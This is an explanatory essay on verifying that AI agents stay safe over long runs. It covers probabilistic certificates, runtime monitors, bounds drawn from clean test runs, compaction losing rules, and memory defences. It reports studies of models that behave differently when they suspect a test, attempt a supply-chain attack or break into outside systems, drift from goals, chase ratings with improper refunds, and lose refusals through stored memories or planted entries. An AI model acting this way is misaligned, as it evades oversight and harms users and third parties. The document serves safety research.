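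A similar argument applies to a language model with fixed weights and a context of limited length. Suppose it can issue a harmful command at any step, no gate stops it, and it samples from all tokens, each with a positive probability. There are finitely many possible contexts, so the probability of the command at each step has a minimum above zero. A violation is then certain eventually, although the probability at each step may be so small that it makes no difference to any real run. A violation is no longer certain if a gate blocks the command or the run ends, because the system then has a set of safe states that it can't leave.

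Wu and colleagues turn their theorem into a method for systems with known dynamics but an unknown distribution of disturbances. They first find an invariant set, then bound the chance of failure before the system reaches it. To get this bound, they look for a score that grows by at least a fixed factor at each step outside the set. If the score starts at 1 or more, at least doubles each time and can't exceed 1,000 outside the set, the system arrives within ten steps. The risk is confined to those steps, so if each has at most a 0.1% chance of breaking this pattern, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 0.999^10, or about 99%.

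The 0.1% comes from recorded disturbances, so there is also a small chance that the sample was unrepresentative. By the paper's formula, a score with 15 adjustable coefficients needs about 57,600 independent samples to limit that chance to one in a million.

The average risk per step among agents that have not yet failed can also fall without any agent becoming safer. Suppose half of a company's agents have a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half have none. After 1,000 steps, nearly all the faulty agents have failed and the average risk among the remaining agents is close to zero, but about half of the original agents have caused a violation.

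### A score that limits the total risk

Adding up per-step risks is difficult when they depend on everything the agent has accumulated. A supermartingale certificate gives a limit on the total directly. It is a function V that assigns each state a score, subject to three conditions:

- The score is never negative.
- Every bad state has a score of at least 1.
- From any other state, the expected score after the next step is no higher than the current score.

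The chance of ever reaching a bad state is at most V₀, the score of the initial state. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to verify neural controllers.

To prove the bound, we freeze each run's score at its first bad state. The expected score still never rises, so after any number of steps it is at most V₀. Let f be the fraction of runs that have failed by then. Failed runs have scores of at least 1 and the others at least 0, so the expected score is at least f. Therefore f is at most V₀, no matter how many steps the runs take.

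An inductive invariant is a special case in which every state inside the invariant has a score of 0 and every state outside it has a score of 1. All three conditions then hold and V₀ is 0, so the probability of failure is 0.

For a case with real uncertainty, consider an agent that keeps copies of a safety rule in its notes. At each step it gains a copy with probability 2/3 and loses one with probability 1/3, and the bad state is having no copies left. With n copies, let the score be 1/2^n. The expected score after one step is

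(2/3) × 1/2^(n+1) + (1/3) × 1/2^(n−1) = 1/2^n,

which equals the current score. An agent that starts with seven copies therefore has at most a 1/128 chance, or about 0.8%, of ever losing the rule.

The agent here could lose any number of copies in a row, so it could leave any set of safe states. The risk still falls because the notes gain one copy every three steps on average. This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes a bounded safe region and these notes can grow without limit.

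### A score that may rise slightly

Now suppose the notes have room for only 18 copies. When the notes are full, the agent can lose a copy but not gain one, so the expected score rises by about 0.0000013. The third condition fails in this one state, which makes the certificate invalid.

A weaker certificate allows the expected score to rise by up to c at each step. After T steps the expected frozen score is at most V₀ + cT, so this is also the limit on the chance of failure within T steps. With V₀ = 0.01 and c = 0.000001, it gives:

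| Steps | Highest possible chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 11% |
| 990,000 or more | 100% (no information) |

When the limit reaches 100%, the certificate no longer rules anything out, but the agent hasn't necessarily failed. The agent with room for 18 copies is certain to fail eventually, after about 1.6 million steps on average. Each additional copy halves c. With room for 40, the limit takes about 33 billion steps to rise by one percentage point, which is good enough for most uses, though the assurance is still bounded.

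*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes this weaker kind of certificate, the c-martingale, as widely used, citing Kushner (1967) and Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012). A c-martingale gives only an upper bound on the probability of failure. If that bound is 50%, the system may be dangerous, or the score may be a poor choice. The paper also derives conditions for an upper bound on the probability that the system stays safe, and an engineer who has both bounds can distinguish the two cases.

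### Finding a score for a neural controller

The score in the notes example was easy to guess, but for a neural controller, researchers usually train a second network to produce it. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) alternate between training the score and checking it. When the verifier finds a state that may break a condition, the next round of training uses that state to correct the score and, if necessary, the controller.

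The verifier has to cover infinitely many states, so it checks the centre of each cell in a grid and uses a limit on how steeply the score can change to cover the rest of the cell. Badings and colleagues use this method to prove that a system reaches a goal without passing through an unsafe state, and scale the score so that it is at most 1 at the start. Every unsafe state then needs a score of at least 100 for a 99% guarantee, and at least a million for 99.9999%. High levels of assurance therefore take a lot of computation, because the score must climb very steeply between the start and the unsafe states, which requires an extremely fine grid.

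They reduced the problem by training the network to produce the logarithm of the score, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8 for the 99.9999% guarantee. Together with tighter estimates of steepness, this let them prove guarantees at that level. The proofs cover a run only until the agent reaches the goal, so they don't show that it stays safe if it continues afterwards.

UniQQ, a tool by Zhi and colleagues, first looks for the strongest guarantee, a proof that the controller is safe under every possible sensor error. It then looks for a bound on the risk over an endless run. If that bound is too weak, it calculates a bound for a fixed horizon, and this bound worsens linearly or exponentially with time. The researchers tested UniQQ on four standard control problems. A version of the conditions based on k-induction reduced the verification effort by 25% on average.

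An earlier approach, from *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022), unrolls the system instead. It computes a sound upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps for controllers that choose their actions at random. The method groups similar states, calculates a range for the probability of each action in a group (for example, 20% to 40%), and assumes the worst case within those ranges. Wide ranges make the bound too loose to be useful, so the tool splits groups until the ranges are narrow enough. As with other forms of unrolling, longer horizons require more computation.

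In all three papers, the controller has no memory and chooses its action from the current state of the environment. Marzari and colleagues mention recurrent networks and transformers only when listing tools that check one decision at a time. The theory allows memory, since V can be a function of both the environment state and the memory, as it was for the copies of the rule, but the grid becomes too large. With 100 points per dimension, a system described by two numbers needs 10,000 points, and adding 32 hidden memory values multiplies that by 10^64. Badings and colleagues make the grid finer only where necessary, but this can't offset growth on that scale.

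A small summary of the past is easier to work with than the full history. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) pairs each environment state with the state of an automaton that tracks the property, much like the approvals automaton with its "idle" and "waiting" states. A score on these pairs can therefore depend on what has happened before.

Their method also gets the score from the value function, which reinforcement learning already estimates. This function gives the expected total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. They proved that, with suitable rewards, subtracting this value from a constant gives a certificate that the agent satisfies a safety or liveness property with probability 1. Their experiments used a finite grid world. An automaton with a few states adds little to a problem of that size, but a language model's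 context would be far too large to include in the same way.

### When the environment differs from the model

A certificate applies to the model the engineer checked, and a deployed agent may face different conditions. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that, at each step, either moves 0.01 units towards a target or slips back by the same distance. On flat ground it slips a quarter of the time, so its distance from the target falls by 0.005 units per step on average, which proves that it eventually reaches the target. On a slope it slips more often, so the proof no longer applies.

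A few slips could be bad luck, so the monitor accumulates evidence by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on a slip at each step. At half the maximum stake, a slip multiplies its wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, these multipliers average exactly 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1. By the same argument as for certificates, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. The monitor raises an alarm at 100, and 15 slips in a row from the start would trigger it.

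The 1% limit on false alarms holds over the entire run, however long. By contrast, a test with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would have a 99% chance of raising at least one within 500 steps. Giacobbe and colleagues give no similar guarantee that the monitor will detect a real problem in time. The monitor can also test only the conditions the run has encountered, so if a robot has not yet reached the slope, its run provides no evidence about the slope.

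### Learning the risks from recorded runs

For a language-model agent there is usually no model of the environment to begin with. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that learns one from recorded runs. One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has four stages:

1. An expert chooses a few yes/no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state of the model.
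2. The tool counts how often one state follows another in the recorded runs. In the example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, which gives a probability of about 17%.
3. A probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of staying safe from each state.
4. During a new run, the monitor looks up this chance for the current state. If it is below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

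Without the monitor, 40.6% of GPT-4o-mini's runs on simulated household tasks were unsafe, and the agent completed 59.4% of its tasks. With a threshold of 90%, warnings reduced unsafe runs to 14.1% and completed tasks to 47.7%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe runs to 2.6% and completed tasks to 10.4%.

The monitor also warned of every violation in seven driving scenarios in advance. With the threshold at 30%, it raised no alarms during the safe test drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. At 70%, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but every safe scenario also triggered an alarm.

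Under ProbGuard's accuracy guarantee, the calculated chance of staying safe is probably close to the true one if there are enough recorded runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household models need between 530 and 100,000 runs each to keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. They deliberately used only 30, to test whether the monitor was useful in practice, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models they tested. An error of 10 points is also large for a long-running agent, because a true 90% chance of staying safe could appear as 99%.

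Small errors matter even more in the driving models. The car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, and some of the other transitions have probabilities below one in 100,000. A tiny error in one of these probabilities compounds over thousands of steps, so the strongest form of the guarantee would require an impractical number of runs. The researchers instead use a weaker form that needs between 185 and 1,016 runs, but this means treating any transition missing from the recordings as impossible.

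Both forms assume that the agent's future depends only on the current state of the model. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by leaving something important out of the chosen facts, such as delayed effects or the agent's history.

ProbGuard's method can go wrong on Version A. Suppose an engineer records 30 runs of 100 steps each, tracking whether a deletion request is waiting and whether a file is missing, and no file goes missing in any run. The printed algorithm includes only states that occur in the recordings, so the model has no bad state and predicts that the agent will stay safe forever. Also tracking whether the rule is in the context doesn't change this prediction, because the rule was there at every recorded step.

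The engineer could add the bad state by hand. In its standard form, ProbGuard then adds one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, even those that never occurred. If half of the 3,000 recorded requests were deletions and three states could follow each one, the model would give every deletion request a 1 in 1,503 chance of ending in a violation. That risk is constant, so the model would predict that failure is certain in the long run. It would predict the same for version B, which never fails, because the two versions behave identically for the first 200 steps and produce the same recordings.

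## What short test runs show about long runs

The 30 clean recordings of version A don't show that it never fails, but they do limit how often it can fail within 100 steps. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long series of clean runs would be a remarkable coincidence, so a tester can rule out large values. The usual cut-off for "remarkable" is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

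p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and they call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 30 runs it is about 10%. The 95% describes the method: an agent whose true failure rate is above the bound has less than one chance in 20 of producing n clean runs. It doesn't mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

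After 3,000 clean runs of 100 steps, the upper bound on the risk of failure is about 0.1% per run. To extend this to a 10,000-step run, the tester has to divide it into 100 stretches and assume that each stretch, if nothing has gone wrong before it, is as risky as a fresh run. Compounding 0.1% over 100 stretches then gives a risk of at most about 10% for the whole run.

| Clean runs of 100 steps | Upper bound on the risk per run | Upper bound for 100 stretches in a row, if each behaves like a fresh run |
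|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/n is a little too high with only ten runs. A test is still useful after one failure. If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

The middle column holds only if the runs are independent and typical of how people will use the agent. If an agent always gives the same reply to the same prompt, running it 3,000 times on one list of requests provides no more information than running it once. The last column holds only if the risk also stays constant as the agent's memory fills up.

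### A test that version A always passes

Version A of the file-cleaning agent keeps its rule for 200 steps, so it passes every 100-step test, no matter how many the tester runs. As the number of tests grows, the bound on the risk per run approaches zero. This is correct for the first 100 steps, where the true risk is zero, but the bound doesn't apply to later stretches. The third stretch begins at step 201, when the rule is gone. If half the requests are deletions, version A's chance of getting through that stretch without a violation is 1 in 2^100.

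With the same mix of requests, a slightly longer run of 210 steps has ten chances to go wrong and catches the fault with a probability of 99.9%. The 3,000 short runs take 300,000 steps in total. However, a tester who doesn't know about the 200-entry limit has no reason to choose 210 steps over 150. If the limit were 200,000 entries, both tests would miss the fault.

The tester could also start from a fuller memory. A 100-step run from a saved context of 150 entries, which loses the rule after 51 steps, has 49 chances to catch the fault. For real agents, a tester can copy the memories of deployed agents and start each test from a randomly chosen copy. The bound then applies to the average risk over memories like those in the sample. It still doesn't cover an agent that has been running for longer than any in the sample.

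### How many steps a low risk requires

A million-step run needs a per-step risk as low as 10^-8. Showing this by testing takes about 300 million independent steps without a failure, because 3 divided by 300 million is 10^-8. One agent taking a step per second would need nine and a half years.

The tester could instead run the agent 300 times for the full million steps, which also takes 300 million steps. If all 300 runs are clean, the risk per run is at most 1%, and the tester doesn't have to assume that late steps resemble early ones. Short runs do save waiting time, though. With enough computers, three million runs of 100 steps finish in under two minutes, while 300 runs of a million steps take almost 12 days.

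A clean run is also evidence only if the failure could have happened and someone would have noticed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases like the four in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The search found those four again and no others of similar or worse severity. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and a model without internet access can't break into an outside system. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of tests in which the model did have access.

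### Errors that lead to more errors

Several experiments have tested whether the risk stays constant in real language models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task that depends on memory but is otherwise very easy. The model received a dictionary that gave each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total.

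When the models answered without reasoning first, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models were also almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only add two numbers. The difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of a total.

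Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To test whether the length of the context or its content was responsible, Sinha and colleagues edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old errors could not lower the score directly.

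Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. Larger models handled long contexts better but still showed this effect.

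Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. Their written reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers, which may explain why the errors had no influence. Training models to reason may also make them less likely to continue earlier patterns.

Self-conditioning can affect long-run safety through errors that are not themselves violations. The compounding formula uses the risk of a first violation, after a history that contains none, so whether one violation leads to another doesn't change the result. But most errors are not violations. An agent that misreads a date or files a document in the wrong folder hasn't broken a safety rule, and the mistake stays in its context. If such mistakes make worse ones more likely, the risk of a first violation rises during the run, and short tests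 underestimate it.

Some evidence suggests that the same pattern occurs in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and judged that errors caused by earlier errors contributed to roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools and web searches), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are percentages of failed runs, not of all runs, and the judgements are subjective.

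Reasoning models also managed much longer tasks in a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with a success rate of at least 80%, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. If errors are spread evenly, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. That is about 10,000 times the error rate of 10^-8 needed for a million steps, though today's models are probably better and a wrong sum is not a safety violation.

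### Agents that keep or lose their goal

A second group of experiments looked at goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set the agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions, and the available stocks served one goal or the other. In some runs, emails and news articles pushed the agent towards the opposite goal. In others, the agent had to pursue one goal for up to 64 steps and then switch to its main one.

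In 240 runs that required a switch of goals, some with more than 90,000 tokens of history, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new investments never drifted from the main goal, although the model sometimes failed to sell all of its old stocks. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such drift is about 1.3%. The other three models drifted more the longer they had pursued the temporary goal, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

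The bound for Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies only to the conditions of those 240 runs. Their prompt stressed that the agent should follow its goal and ignore everything else. In a different setting, where the prompt only stated the goal and the messages argued against it, the same model scored above 0.9 on a drift scale from 0 to 1.

Arike and colleagues also tried to find the cause of the drift. Filling the history with one repeated token produced little drift, so the distance from the original instruction was probably not the main problem. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with random text produced more drift, which suggests that agents copy patterns from their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

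Newer models do better on the same test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 steps under pressure, while the older GPT-4o mini did. Each model had only ten runs, which is too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 26% per run.

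Menon and colleagues then gave each model the history of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, and had it continue for ten more steps with the original goal still in the prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted in their own runs, moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

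An agent that behaves well when it starts with an empty memory may therefore still behave badly when it starts with other memories. On their own, these models might never produce a memory that leads to bad behaviour, since they did not drift in the ordinary test. But an agent can inherit one if it takes over another agent's work, reads shared notes, or has its underlying model replaced in the middle of a long run.

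The effect also depended on the length of the history and on the task. When the inherited run included a change of goal, most models drifted more after a 32-step first phase than after a 16-step one. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift after 32 steps. In a second simulation, where agents set the order of the queue in a hospital emergency room, models recovered much better. After inheriting a run with outside pressure but no change of goal, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift.

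### Summaries and stored experience

Risk can also jump at a single event. In the email experiment with gpt-oss-120b described in the first section, 100 sessions without a failure before compaction put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. That bound was correct, but it applied only to contexts that the software had not summarised. After compaction, the failure rate was 30%.

Testing the quality of an agent's summaries may not reveal problems that appear later in a long run. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can score well on overall recall and still lack the exact identifier or date needed for a later action. They also warn that malicious text saved to memory during an ordinary session may have no effect until much later, so that session can look clean.

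Even an agent's own successful work can change how it behaves later. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software repairs three times and write down the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code. With the same model weights, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

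Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references and to decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%, but the agent was still far less cautious than it had been with no memory.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models of the time sets of past cases in which a shortcut, such as a service agent offering a refund, had earned good feedback. The 40 sets covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. None of the models behaved unsafely without the past cases. With them, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that served the feedback rather than the user or the company more than 60% of the time. The researchers wrote the past cases by hand, so the figure measures how strongly memory can influence a model, not how often this happens in use.

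They also followed one simulated customer-service agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B, for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. A tester who stopped after 50 rounds would have seen no warning of this. Each check used only ten questions, and the experiment covered a single scenario, so the timing could easily be different in another run.

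Agents that retrain themselves changed more gradually. Shao and colleagues checked two small models every ten steps during 200 steps of self-training and found that safety declined steadily. A tester can notice such a decline early, whereas the customer-service agent showed no sign of change beforehand.

All these experiments are short compared with weeks of continuous use. Most run for no more than 100 turns or rounds, or a little over 100,000 tokens. Menon and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation of a vending-machine business, as showing that even capable models can fail catastrophically over more than 20 million tokens. The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the improvement in goal drift suggests that current ones may be more stable. But even if a model stays stable for 30 steps, its stability over 3,000 has to be tested separately.

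### Models that suspect a test

Besides lacking the agent's accumulated memory, a test can differ from real use because some models notice signs that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases.

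A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it and still behave as usual. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion matters, using tools that examine a model's internal workings. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

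In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the difference is typical, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test could understate its cheating in real use by a factor of almost five.

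Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such an attack spreads malicious code through software that others rely on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations, where the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In other cases it attacked even though it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people.

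Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they did so because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

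The rule of three shows how much information could be lost when a model recognises tests. Suppose that in 96% of the 3,000 clean runs from the start of this section, the model considered that it might be in a test. In the worst case, those runs provide no evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't consider this. That leaves 120 informative runs, so the bound on the risk per run rises from 0.1% to 2.5%, and the bound over 100 stretches rises from about 10% to about 92%. Restoring the original bounds would take 75,000 clean runs. The real loss is probably smaller, since many models will behave the same way whether or not they consider the possibility of a test, but calculating it requires measuring the effect on behaviour.

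If an agent has memory, its suspicion that it is being tested is part of its state and can change during a run. An agent starts a 100-step test with almost no history, but one that has managed the same inbox for a month has a month of evidence that the inbox is real. If the agent is more careful when it suspects a test, its risk could rise as that evidence accumulates, and short runs would not show the increase. A gate's guarantee doesn't have this weakness, because the proof covers even an agent that behaves perfectly in every test and badly afterwards.

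## Joining bounded proofs through resets and checkpoints

A proof that covers 150 steps gives no information about step 151. But if, after step 150, the agent is back in a state where the proof applies, the same proof covers the next 150 steps. Bounded proofs can therefore cover an agent that runs indefinitely, provided that something keeps returning it to such a state.

### The joining rule

Let S be a set of states that contains every initial state, and let H be a number of steps. Suppose a verifier proves two things about every run that starts in S:

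- No bad state occurs in its first H steps.
- After H steps, it is in S again.

The system then never reaches a bad state, however long it runs. A run can be divided into stretches of H steps. The first stretch starts in S because every initial state is in S. It also ends in S, so the second stretch starts there, and by induction so does every later one. Because every stretch starts in S, none contains a bad state.

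A solver can check both conditions with one formula, which contains H copies of the transition relation T:

S(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(s_H) ∨ ¬S(s_H))

If the formula is unsatisfiable, both conditions hold.

S is an inductive invariant that only has to hold at checkpoints, the moments when one stretch ends and the next begins. With H = 1, it is an ordinary inductive invariant. With a larger H, the run may leave S between checkpoints, so S can describe a freshly restarted agent without describing everything the agent might accumulate during a stretch. But the solver has to unroll H steps, so long stretches take a lot of computation to verify.

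A proof of the first condition alone covers only H steps. For example, version A of the file-cleaning agent has lost its rule after 200 safe steps, so we can't apply the proof again from there.

### Restarting version A every 150 steps

Suppose ordinary software restarts version A after every 150 steps and gives it a fresh context that contains only the rule. Let S be the set of states in which no file is missing and the context contains only the rule.

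In a stretch that starts in S, the rule stays in the context for all 150 steps. The agent refuses every deletion, so no file goes missing. The restart, which counts as part of the last step, then restores the original context and returns the system to S. Both conditions hold, so version A never deletes a file without approval. Without restarts, it could do so at step 201. Any restart interval up to 200 steps works, but with an interval of 201, the agent could delete a file in the last step of the first stretch.

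The restart can also keep part of the history. If it keeps the n most recent records after the rule, the rule lasts for 200 − n steps. An agent that restarts every 150 steps can therefore keep 50 records, and one that restarts every 20 steps can keep 180.

### What a restart leaves behind

In this example, the context is the agent's only memory. A real restart usually clears the context and leaves everything else in place. Ding and colleagues list several kinds of state that can outlast a session, and each one adds something to the checkpoint condition:

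| What survives the restart | How it can affect a later stretch | What S could require |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and files | The agent reads them again | A limit on their size and format |
| Permissions and credentials | The agent still has access that it no longer needs | Only the access that the next stretch's proof allows for |
| Open commitments, such as a half-finished purchase | Another system may complete them | A complete list of them, or none |
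| Sent messages | Replies arrive later | Nothing, so the proof has to allow for any reply |

Ding and colleagues note that an agent that resets after each task automatically satisfies several requirements on stored data. For example, it keeps no copies of records that the user has deleted. This is true only if the reset clears everything. They also describe rollback, which undoes the effects of bad stored data, as the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed.

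A single notes file is enough to break the proof for version A. Suppose the agent writes one line to the file during each stretch, and at each restart the software loads the whole file into the context after the rule. The first 51 stretches start with 0 to 50 notes and are safe. The 52nd starts with 51 notes, so the rule drops out of the context after 149 steps, and the agent can delete a file at the last step of that stretch, which is step 7,800 of the run.

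If the verifier's model leaves out the notes file, the proof still succeeds, but it applies to a different system. If the model includes the file and S allows any number of notes, the first condition fails. The engineer can repair the proof by adding "the file has at most 50 lines" to S and having the software enforce that limit.

Version A checks only whether the rule is present, so the wording of the notes doesn't affect it. But a language model might read "the user has approved all clean-ups" and start deleting files even though the rule is still in its context. S then has to cover every text the file may contain, and the agent has to be safe with all of them.

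### Summaries as checkpoints

For language-model agents, the most common kind of restart is compaction. The checkpoint condition must then require the summary to contain every rule that still applies, and summaries often omit some.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no wrapping or adapting it, and no internet access. On average, the first summary was missing 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth was missing 1.9, even though the instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for constraints to be kept. The average number of missing rules per summary ranged from 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The missing rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

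Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone. They attribute the difference to the model summarising what it needs to continue the task, which does not include the prohibitions.

Losses can also build up over several checkpoints. Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Existing agent software can behave like version A. One tool Chen tested, from Microsoft's AutoGen framework, keeps only recent messages, and the agent broke the rule in all 20 runs.

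Software can easily test whether a known sentence is in the new context and restore it if it is missing. Chen's method of pinning rules through compaction works this way. It added about 47 tokens to the context, and agents still completed 99% of the actions the rules allowed.

But the software first has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that collects the user's constraints and stores them separately from the summary. It kept more than 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries, but a proof that relies on this condition needs every rule that could prevent a violation.

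*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole summary instead of individual rules. While one model writes the summary, the agent continues working with its full context. A language-model judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans the agent used in those steps. If something is missing, the system corrects the summary before the agent switches to it. This raised success rates on coding and web-search tasks by up to 8.8 percentage points.

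The test covers only two to four steps on average. That was enough to reveal most errors that affected the agent's work, since 88% appeared within three steps on coding tasks and all appeared within two on web searches. But a safety rule may not become relevant until much later. If no deletion request arrives during those steps, the agent's behaviour won't show the judge that "delete nothing without approval" is missing.

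### Notes that stop being true

If an agent's notes are a short form with yes/no fields, a verifier can check a stretch of the agent's run from every possible version of the form. Free-text notes need other restrictions. In either format, an accurate note can become false when the world changes.

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that repays a friend through a payment app. It looks up the friend's phone number, finds the matching account and stores the result. If the number later passes to someone else and the assistant reuses the stored result, it pays a stranger.

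One remedy is to store each note with the lookups that justified it. Before reusing the note, the software repeats those lookups and discards the note if any result has changed. In tests of this method, the environment changed without warning after the third of six sessions. Agents with ordinary notes then acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 sessions on action tasks. Agents without memory and agents with checked notes each did so in one session. The checks rejected all 537 outdated notes in the first session after the change.

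How much a passed check guarantees depends on which facts the software looks up. For the payment, it looks up every fact that determines the right account. For "my most played song" in a large music library, checking every song would take too long, so the software confirms that the library contains the same songs and rereads the play counts of only the top few. If a song jumps from far down the list to first place, the check misses it. Any check can also miss a change between the lookup and the action.

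### What certified memory defences guarantee

Other people may write to an agent's memory too. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) considers a company assistant that answers employees' questions using a shared store of past entries. An attacker plants a false entry, such as a wrong spending limit, and waits for someone to ask about it. SMSR has two defences with different guarantees.

The first is a digital signature, which a trusted server adds to each entry when the agent saves it. The system ignores entries without a valid signature, and an attacker who can write to the database but doesn't have the secret key has a negligible chance of forging one. In the tests, this reduced the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero. The signature proves that an entry came through the normal route, but not that it is true. If an attacker persuades the agent to save a false claim, the server signs it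 like any other entry.

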